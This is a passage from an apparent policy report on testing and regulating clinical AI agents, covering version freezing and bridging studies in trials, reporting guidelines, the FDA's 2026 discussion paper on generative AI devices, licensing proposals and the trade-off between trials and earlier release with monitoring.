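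The simplest response to model changes is to freeze the agent for the whole trial, so that the result belongs to one identifiable system. The model's name is not enough to identify that system. Ko and colleagues point out that products sold as "GPT-4" included several versions with different performance, and that the same model can behave differently through a website, where hidden instructions may apply, than through a direct software connection. The standing instructions and settings also need to stay fixed, because changing even one setting can amount to testing a different agent. Ko and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4o worked through four emergency cases 250 times at each of five levels of temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. With examination findings included, its leading diagnosis was right 100% of the time at the lowest level and 89.4%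 at the highest.

Freezing the model has drawbacks. The supplier has to keep an old version running, and known weaknesses stay in place unless the protocol allows urgent safety fixes. When the study ends, hospitals may have excellent evidence about an agent that is no longer sold. Freezing matters less in small early studies. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022), in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, see value in improving a system between rounds of such a study, if researchers do so safely and report each change. The experts they consulted were much more doubtful about changes during a comparative trial.

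After the trial, each new version could be tested on a fixed set of stored cases and then in a small live bridging study. The stored cases should include every near-miss from the trial, and developers must not tune the agent on them. The bridging study might include 300 patients, with a clinician approving every dose. If the old version made near-misses with 5% of patients, a study of this size would have about a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. It would be too small to detect a doubling of serious harm, which is much rarer. Bridging therefore protects against updates that make the agent noticeably worse, but the evidence on rare harm still comes from the older version.

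*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a stricter sequence for agents that suggest changes to their own instructions or tools. Developers freeze each proposed update and record a digital fingerprint of it before independent auditors draw their test cases. An update that passes enters a limited live test, which uses either stopping thresholds fixed in advance or statistics that allow for repeated looks at the data. This order is sensible because it keeps anyone from adapting the update to the test, but the proposal isn't specific to medicine and still needs a study with a real agent.

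*Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) goes further by reusing patients' results from the old model's trial. Its BRIDGE design is for models that flag people at high risk. If the old and new models both flag a patient, the new trial can count that patient's earlier result, so recruitment concentrates on people whom only the new model flags. Across breast cancer, heart disease and sepsis, the old model had also flagged about half of the patients in the new model's highest-risk 5% when both models predicted the same outcome, but the overlap fell as low as 2.5% when they predicted different outcomes. In simulated breast-screening trials, the design reduced the number of new patients by 46.6%.

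Reuse is valid only if a flagged patient would have received the same care and had the same result in either trial. The population, outcome and treatment must match, and clinicians must follow the model's advice to the same degree. These conditions are harder to meet for an agent because it makes many decisions in a row. If two versions agree on 90% of dose changes, then for a patient with four changes they agree on all of them about 66% of the time. For an agent that takes 20 steps, the figure would be 12%. Two versions may also choose the same dose but explain it differently, and a patient may take the tablets after one explanation but not the other. BRIDGE could work for a narrow agent with few decisions per patient, though researchers would first have to show that the wording of the explanations makes little difference.

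A platform trial allows the model to change during the study. Researchers assign patients to usual care or the agent's current version under one continuing protocol, replacing old versions as new ones arrive. The clinics, outcome measures and safety board stay in place, which saves the year or so needed to start a new trial. Researchers should compare each version's patients mainly with usual-care patients from the same months, because usual care also changes over time. But frequent updates leave few patients for each version. If the trial enrols 1,000 people a month, half of them are assigned to the agent, and a new version arrives every four months, each version gets about 2,000 patients, about half of the 4,120 required before any allowance for clustering. To draw stronger conclusions, researchers must assume that successive versions are similar enough to pool their results.

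For the blood-pressure agent, the most reasonable plan is to freeze one version for the main trial and test small updates with stored cases and bridging. A new base model or a longer list of permitted drugs should lead to a new comparison with usual care, and the trial's clinics could form a platform for such comparisons. A developer can write these rules down before release. US regulators already accept such documents, called predetermined change control plans, which describe future changes to a device and how the manufacturer will test them.

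Behaviour can also drift without any update. Lenz notes that US quality rules call for new checks when a manufacturer changes a design, but a generative system's performance may shift without a distinct change to trigger them. An agent that keeps notes on its patients is a likely example. In *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, Jiang and Colditz (2026) propose following individual agents over time, as epidemiologists follow groups of people. They treat the base model as the agent's genetic makeup and measure the agent's age by the work it has done. Such a study could show, for example, that copies of the blood-pressure agent check potassium less often after 10,000 patients, but because it is observational, it would not by itself show why.

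### What the reporting guidelines require

Other researchers can use a trial's results only if its report identifies what the trial tested. Four reporting guidelines cover most stages from first use to trial report. DECIDE-AI, the checklist by Vasey and colleagues, is for the first small studies in live care. SPIRIT-AI covers trial protocols, and its companion CONSORT-AI covers trial reports. TRIPOD-LLM is for studies that develop, tune or evaluate language models.

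| Guideline | What it asks for | Main gap for agents |
|---|---|---|
| DECIDE-AI (2022) | 27 items, covering matters such as intended use, safety and how people work with the system; a comparison group is optional | Written for decision support "rather than autonomous agents" |
| SPIRIT-AI (2020) | Version, input data, output, users' skills, effect on decisions, plan for analysing errors | Leaves out systems that keep learning; no item on permissions, memory or escalation |
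| CONSORT-AI (2020) | Much the same, as carried out in the trial | The same gaps; no item on standing instructions or model settings |
| TRIPOD-LLM (2025) | Model name, version and last training date, prompts, fine-tuning | Not designed for randomised trials |

Despite its age, SPIRIT-AI is relevant to agents because its list of possible AI outputs includes closed-loop actions, such as adjusting a drug infusion. But Cruz Rivera and colleagues had only seven published trials to draw on, and they left out continuously learning systems because there were no tangible examples in healthcare yet.

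Most trials don't meet even these requirements. Ko and colleagues checked 74 reports of generative AI trials against CONSORT-AI. Only 17 fully reported the AI system's version, 27 fully reported an error analysis, and 20 gave the system's standing instructions, which the checklist doesn't request. None of the 72 reports to which the item applied fully described how the trial handled poor or missing input. A report had to satisfy every part of an item to count as complete, but counting partial answers raised the average score on this item only to about 5%.

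Some of the failure lies with the checklist. CONSORT-AI's items on input suit scans, which researchers can reject if they are blurred. A patient's message such as "bp bit high again, feel odd" is also poor input, but a resolution threshold can't detect it. For the blood-pressure agent, the protocol should define which readings and answers are unusable, how often the agent asks again, and when it stops asking and calls a clinician.

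Reports that cited CONSORT-AI covered 64% of the applicable items, compared with 47% for those that didn't, so wider use of the guideline would probably improve reporting somewhat. Complete reporting doesn't guarantee a good trial, however, and Vasey and colleagues warn against treating adherence to DECIDE-AI as a sign of sound methods.

Newer guidelines fill only part of the gap. *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* (2026), an international consensus, covers medical studies of these models in general. The *CONSORT 2025 statement* updated the general standard for trial reports, but CONSORT-AI still builds on the 2010 edition. The EQUATOR Network's *Reporting guidelines under development for clinical trials* lists planned extensions for non-inferiority trials and for trials run outside clinics, both of which would apply to the blood-pressure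 study, but it lists none for AI agents.

SPIRIT already requires a description of the treatment detailed enough for others to replicate it. For an agent, that description should include the permitted actions, the connected tools and their versions, the information the agent stores between contacts, and the rule for escalation. The final report should add the date of every change and the number of actions the agent took without anyone's approval.

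## How much evidence regulators should require before release

The blood-pressure trial in the previous section would need about 15,600 patients. Few developers will run a study that large unless someone requires it. In the United States, the decision to require one falls mainly to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices, including software that diagnoses or treats patients.

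The FDA has not yet decided how much evidence to require. On 18 August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, with 26 questions for the public. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, changes no policy, and leaves open whether the agency has the legal power to do what it describes. Covington points out that the FDA published its first discussion paper on medical AI in 2019 and key guidance only years later. Formal rules for generative AI could therefore also be years away, and until then individual FDA decisions will set the precedents.

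### Two agents on the grid

The paper proposes judging a device by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four levels of independence. A device can give information without directing anyone, as a heart-risk score does. It can direct someone to act, for example by urging a patient to seek emergency care. It can also act under a clinician's supervision, or act alone.

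The second axis separates devices that are equally independent. Prescribing an antibiotic for a confirmed strep throat is less dangerous than starting a clot-dissolving drug for a stroke, even if software does both. The same applies to advice. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives two examples from the FDA's paper. Advice about a cream for poison ivy ranks low, and advice about whether to go to hospital with chest pain ranks high.

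The FDA would judge an output by what it does rather than how the developer labels it, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not make an instruction less directive. Conversations can move from giving information to giving instructions, and the agency is considering how to assess them over realistic exchanges. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the FDA is also considering missed and needless escalations as harms.

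Two examples illustrate how the grid might work: an agent that interviews patients before a booked appointment, as AMIE did in Boston, and the blood-pressure agent from the previous section.

| | Interviewer before a visit | Blood-pressure agent |
|---|---|---|
| What it does | Gives the clinician a summary and possible diagnoses | Changes doses and adds drugs without approval |
| Independence | Information; directs action if it sends a patient to hospital | Acts alone |
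| Harm from an error | Usually limited, because a clinician soon sees the patient; severe if it misses an emergency | Potentially severe, such as a fall, kidney damage or a stroke |
| Evidence it might owe | Benchmarks on emergencies and questioning, actors, then supervised use with real patients | All of these, plus tests of dosing and stop commands, silent running and a randomised trial |

The last row is one reasonable reading. The paper suggests that the evidence required should increase with risk but, as Covington notes, doesn't specify how much each part of the grid would require.

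An agent's position on the grid can also change without any change to its software. If the clinic starts using the interviewer's summaries to decide who gets an appointment, patients ranked last might not be seen at all, which makes an error much more serious. The developer's evidence would then cover only the agent's previous use.

In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports the two axes but objects that they give developers and reviewers no consistent way to place a device on them. It wants objective criteria and worked examples. It also warns that sharp boundaries would encourage companies to design products around the categories instead of the risk. Both points seem right, because an agent that tells patients which dose to take, but leaves them to take it, could otherwise be classified as a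 source of information.

The Chamber is less convincing when it objects to presuming that tools for patients are riskier. It argues that the safeguards between an output and a clinical decision matter more than who reads the output. This holds for the interviewer, whose output goes to a doctor. But volunteers in the Oxford experiment often failed to pick out a model's good suggestions, so a patient reading alone is a weak safeguard.

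### Testing the finished product

Before release, a device would go through benchmarking and then what the paper calls "clinical confirmation". Developers would benchmark the finished product, including its instructions, tools and guardrails, because the base model alone may behave differently.

Innolitics lists ten elements that the benchmarks could cover. Three concern safety: recognising emergencies, staying within scope and admitting uncertainty. Four concern clinical skill: medical knowledge, gathering information, calculating doses and communicating clearly. Two test whether performance holds up when someone rewords the input or when the patients come from different groups. The last, which applies only to agents, covers planning within safe limits, noticing when a tool has failed, and pausing for a human before an irreversible action.

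This list is much closer to what an agent needs than a licensing exam is. It also counts excessive refusal as a fault, so an agent cannot pass the scope test by doing nothing. The paper notes that public benchmarks suffer from contamination and saturation. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering whether independent organisations could maintain the test sets and run some of the tests, which would help keep the questions out of training data.

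The paper says developers should fix their pass marks before the official test, but Lenz objects that it doesn't discuss how they should derive them. This is a serious gap, because fixing a pass mark in advance gives little protection if the developer may choose it after seeing how well its agent does in private tests.

Clinical confirmation could take five forms, which the paper puts in order of increasing rigour and exposure of patients:

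1. retrospective evaluation, using stored inputs from real patients
2. silent running, which the paper calls shadow deployment
3. consultations with standardised patients
4. adjudication, in which clinicians judge the device's output on real cases
5. a prospective study, which may be a randomised trial

The FDA says a prospective study may not be necessary in every case. For software that summarises charts, silent running could be enough. The order of tests is less useful for an agent that interviews people, because researchers learn very little about its questions from silent running. Testing the agent with actors is more informative, even though they aren't ill. Adjudication has the same weakness as Utah's agreement rates, since the clinician can't see what the agent failed to ask.

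Open-ended answers also need a standard of comparison. The paper suggests the consensus of a clinical panel or "a median clinician in practice". Digital Health Insights finds it unclear how an average-clinician standard would fit with legal liability for harm. An agent that matches the median doctor on average could also cause a much larger accident, because a thousand copies of it can make the same mistake on the same day, whereas a thousand such doctors make different mistakes and colleagues catch some of them. The pass mark should therefore limit the agent's worst errors as well as its average error.

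### What the FDA has already accepted

The FDA's decisions are narrower than its paper. On 23 December 2025 it cleared software from Updoc, one of the companies now building heart agents for ADVOCATE. According to Innolitics, the software's language model talks to the patient, while a fixed written protocol determines the clinical decision under a clinician's supervision. The Stanford insulin speaker divided the work in much the same way.

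Updoc used the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. Most AI devices so far have counted as moderate risk and generally take this route, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. Novel devices of low or moderate risk can use the de novo route. High-risk devices need premarket approval, for which the developer must produce clinical evidence.

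Fixed rules make equivalence easier to show, because reviewers can inspect every dose the software could recommend. Reviewers still have to check that the model interprets patients' speech correctly, since a sound rule applied to a misheard blood sugar reading could give the wrong dose. The clearance is therefore a useful precedent for using a language model as an interface, but it provides little support for an agent that chooses treatment without fixed rules.

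MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way, which seems to contradict the clearance. Both accounts may be true if the product was not yet on sale, or if MedTech Dive doesn't count software whose decisions come from fixed rules.

Companies in the FDA's TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes) pilot can gather data from real use while exempt from premarket authorisation, according to MedTech Dive. The legal basis is enforcement discretion, which means the FDA chooses not to enforce a rule. The agency often uses such discretion for wellness and self-management software, such as weight logs and medication reminders (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2025).

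TEMPO is the closest the FDA has come to testing early release. Real use will provide data on more patients, and more typical ones, than most trials do. But if everyone in a clinic uses the device, the data will lack a comparison group, as Utah's do. Participating companies could create one cheaply by giving patients access in random order.

### Britain and the European Union

Britain's medical-device regulator has run the AI Airlock programme since 2024. Developers and officials use it to work out how to test AI devices that fit poorly into existing rules. Like TEMPO, it is a place to learn, but taking part does not authorise a product for sale.

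Rule 11 of the European Union's binding Medical Device Regulation classifies diagnostic and treatment software mainly by how much harm a wrong decision could do. Most such software needs review by an independent body, and its developer must supply clinical evidence. For many devices, this evidence can come from existing data or studies of equivalent products rather than a new trial.

Rule 11 has no separate axis for independence. The EU's AI Act partly fills this gap by treating AI devices that need third-party review as high-risk and requiring event logs, risk management and effective human oversight. Those duties were due to apply to medical devices in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to a year. The duties cover three of the five parts of controllability (stopping, records and oversight) more directly than the FDA's grid does. However,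 requiring oversight doesn't show that the overseers catch errors, so that still has to be measured.

### The case for trials first

*GenAI*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments and that their advice differed widely. Much of the disagreement is about when regulators should require the evidence.

The National Health Council, a US coalition of patient organisations, has warned the FDA about premature deployment and insufficient validation. The American Osteopathic Association (2025), a physicians' group, also asked for stronger validation, noting that bias and poor performance often emerge only after deployment.

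Neither concern alone means that every agent needs a trial. The best argument for requiring one is that weaker tests have been wrong in ways nobody predicted. Toronto's kidney model failed on the clinic's new images. At Penda, AI Consult improved the officers' notes without clearly improving their patients' health. A trial is also easier to run before release, because once an agent is widely used, few clinics will agree to go without it to provide a comparison group.

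Trials are a poor fit for software that changes, though. Innolitics says a premarket study tests only one version, fixed months before launch, and warns that the cost can bankrupt a company before it earns anything. Innolitics sells help with FDA submissions and has campaigned for lighter requirements since 2024, but its point about versions is sound, as the Kenyan trial of GPT-4o showed. Even a large trial may miss harms as rare as 1 in 10,000, so monitoring would still be necessary.

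### Licensing an agent like a doctor

Two 2026 articles, one by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel in *JAMA* and the other by Patel and Blumenthal in *JAMA Health Forum*, propose treating clinical AI more like a doctor. According to RAPS, the proposals combine exams and supervised practice with periodic re-evaluation and public reporting. The FDA's paper cites both articles as inspiration for its own approach.

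The strongest reason for this approach is that an agent can do many kinds of work. Harvard Business Review's *How to regulate generative AI in healthcare* (2024) argues that the FDA's usual process, which examines a product for very specific purposes, does not suit generative AI. Under that process, an agent that interviews patients with any complaint would need hundreds of trials, one for each complaint. Medical schools, which face the same problem, test students on a sample of diseases, then let them practise under supervision that decreases as they improve.

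For doctors, the sample is informative because human abilities tend to be correlated. Someone who can manage pneumonia and explain it to a frightened patient can probably also recognise when a chart belongs to the wrong person. Language models' abilities are much less even. Scores on MedQA did not predict which models gave safe advice in NOHARM, and ChatGPT Health's crisis banner disappeared when the message included normal blood results.

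The Chamber makes the related objection that "competency" implies a general ability the device may not have, and it prefers tests of defined tasks. The two sides differ less in practice than in wording, since the FDA would also choose its tests by intended use. Lenz thinks the approach adds little to the verification and validation that developers of other devices already do.

A licence also works partly because the doctor can lose it. An agent has no career to protect, so any penalty must fall on a company or on the clinicians who use it. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing healthcare providers want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for safety and performance, arguing that the companies are best placed to evaluate their products. That seems fair for errors in the agent itself,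 but a hospital should be responsible if it switches off an alert or gives the agent an outdated drug list.

Supervised practice is the most valuable part of the licensing idea, and Utah's waiver already tries something similar. The value of supervision depends on who supervises and what they measure. Practice that ends after a fixed number of approvals by the company's own doctors would be a much weaker test than a residency, where supervisors see the same patients and learn what happened to them.

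### Earlier release and the price of waiting

The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. In its paper, the agency suggests repeating the benchmarks, having clinicians review samples of real cases, and watching for drift. It also raises the possibility of using AI supervisors, though Hall Render notes that these would need evaluation too.

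Innolitics supports this trade because monitoring covers every version on real patients. The Chamber adds that badly calibrated rules could delay access to useful tools. That concern is serious where people have no doctor, because an agent somewhat worse than a good clinic may still be much better than no care. But these patients are also the least likely to have anyone else to notice the agent's mistakes.

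The value of early release depends on the monitoring that follows it. Lenz writes that the FDA has suggested similar trades before but, in her experience, has been reluctant to make them. She also thinks some of the proposed controls may need new legal powers. Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*, reports that the industry group AdvaMed considers the agency's existing powers sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wants it to update its review routes.

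Hospitals may not be able to fill the gap. The American Hospital Association asked the FDA to concentrate monitoring on higher-risk devices and to address shortages of infrastructure and resources, according to 24x7 Magazine. These shortages are likely to affect small and rural hospitals most, and those hospitals may also have the most to gain from an agent. Without effective checks, hundreds of hospitals had adopted the Epic Sepsis Model before the Michigan study showed that it performed poorly.

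A rough calculation shows how important fast monitoring is. Suppose a trial would delay an agent by 18 months, and 10,000 patients a month would otherwise use it. If the agent is good and care is scarce, it would prevent serious harm in two of every 1,000 patients, so 360 patients would be seriously harmed because of the delay. If patients already have decent care, the benefit would be a tenth as large, so the number would be 36. If the agent is bad, it would seriously harm one patient in 1,000, or ten a month, until someone withdraws it.

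Requiring the trial reduces expected harm if the chance that the agent is bad is greater than *D*/(*D* + *H*). Here *D* is the number of harms caused by delaying a good agent, and *H* is the number a bad agent would cause before its withdrawal. With these invented figures, the chance has to exceed:

| | Monitoring stops a bad agent after six months | Monitoring takes five years |
|---|---|---|
| Care is scarce | 86% | 38% |
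| Patients already have decent care | 38% | 6% |

A regulator should release the agent unless it is probably harmful if care is scarce and monitoring is fast, but even a modest suspicion of harm justifies a trial where care is decent and monitoring is slow. The calculation favours waiting because it leaves out the chance that a trial would miss a bad agent. It also requires the regulator to know how much a good agent would help, which is one of the main things a trial would measure.

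A trial before release seems the better choice for the blood-pressure agent in most of the United States, because many patients can already get treatment and a wrong dose may take months to cause visible harm. Supervised release could reasonably come earlier for the interviewer, as long as a clinician sees every patient soon after the interview.

A regulator that approves an agent early can make the monitoring harder to ignore by setting an expiry date on the authorisation, so that a company that reports nothing loses its permission. Otherwise, the regulator has to notice that reports are missing and then prove that the product is unsafe. Britain's conditional support for the skin-cancer software DERM lasts three years, while hospitals collect the missing evidence.
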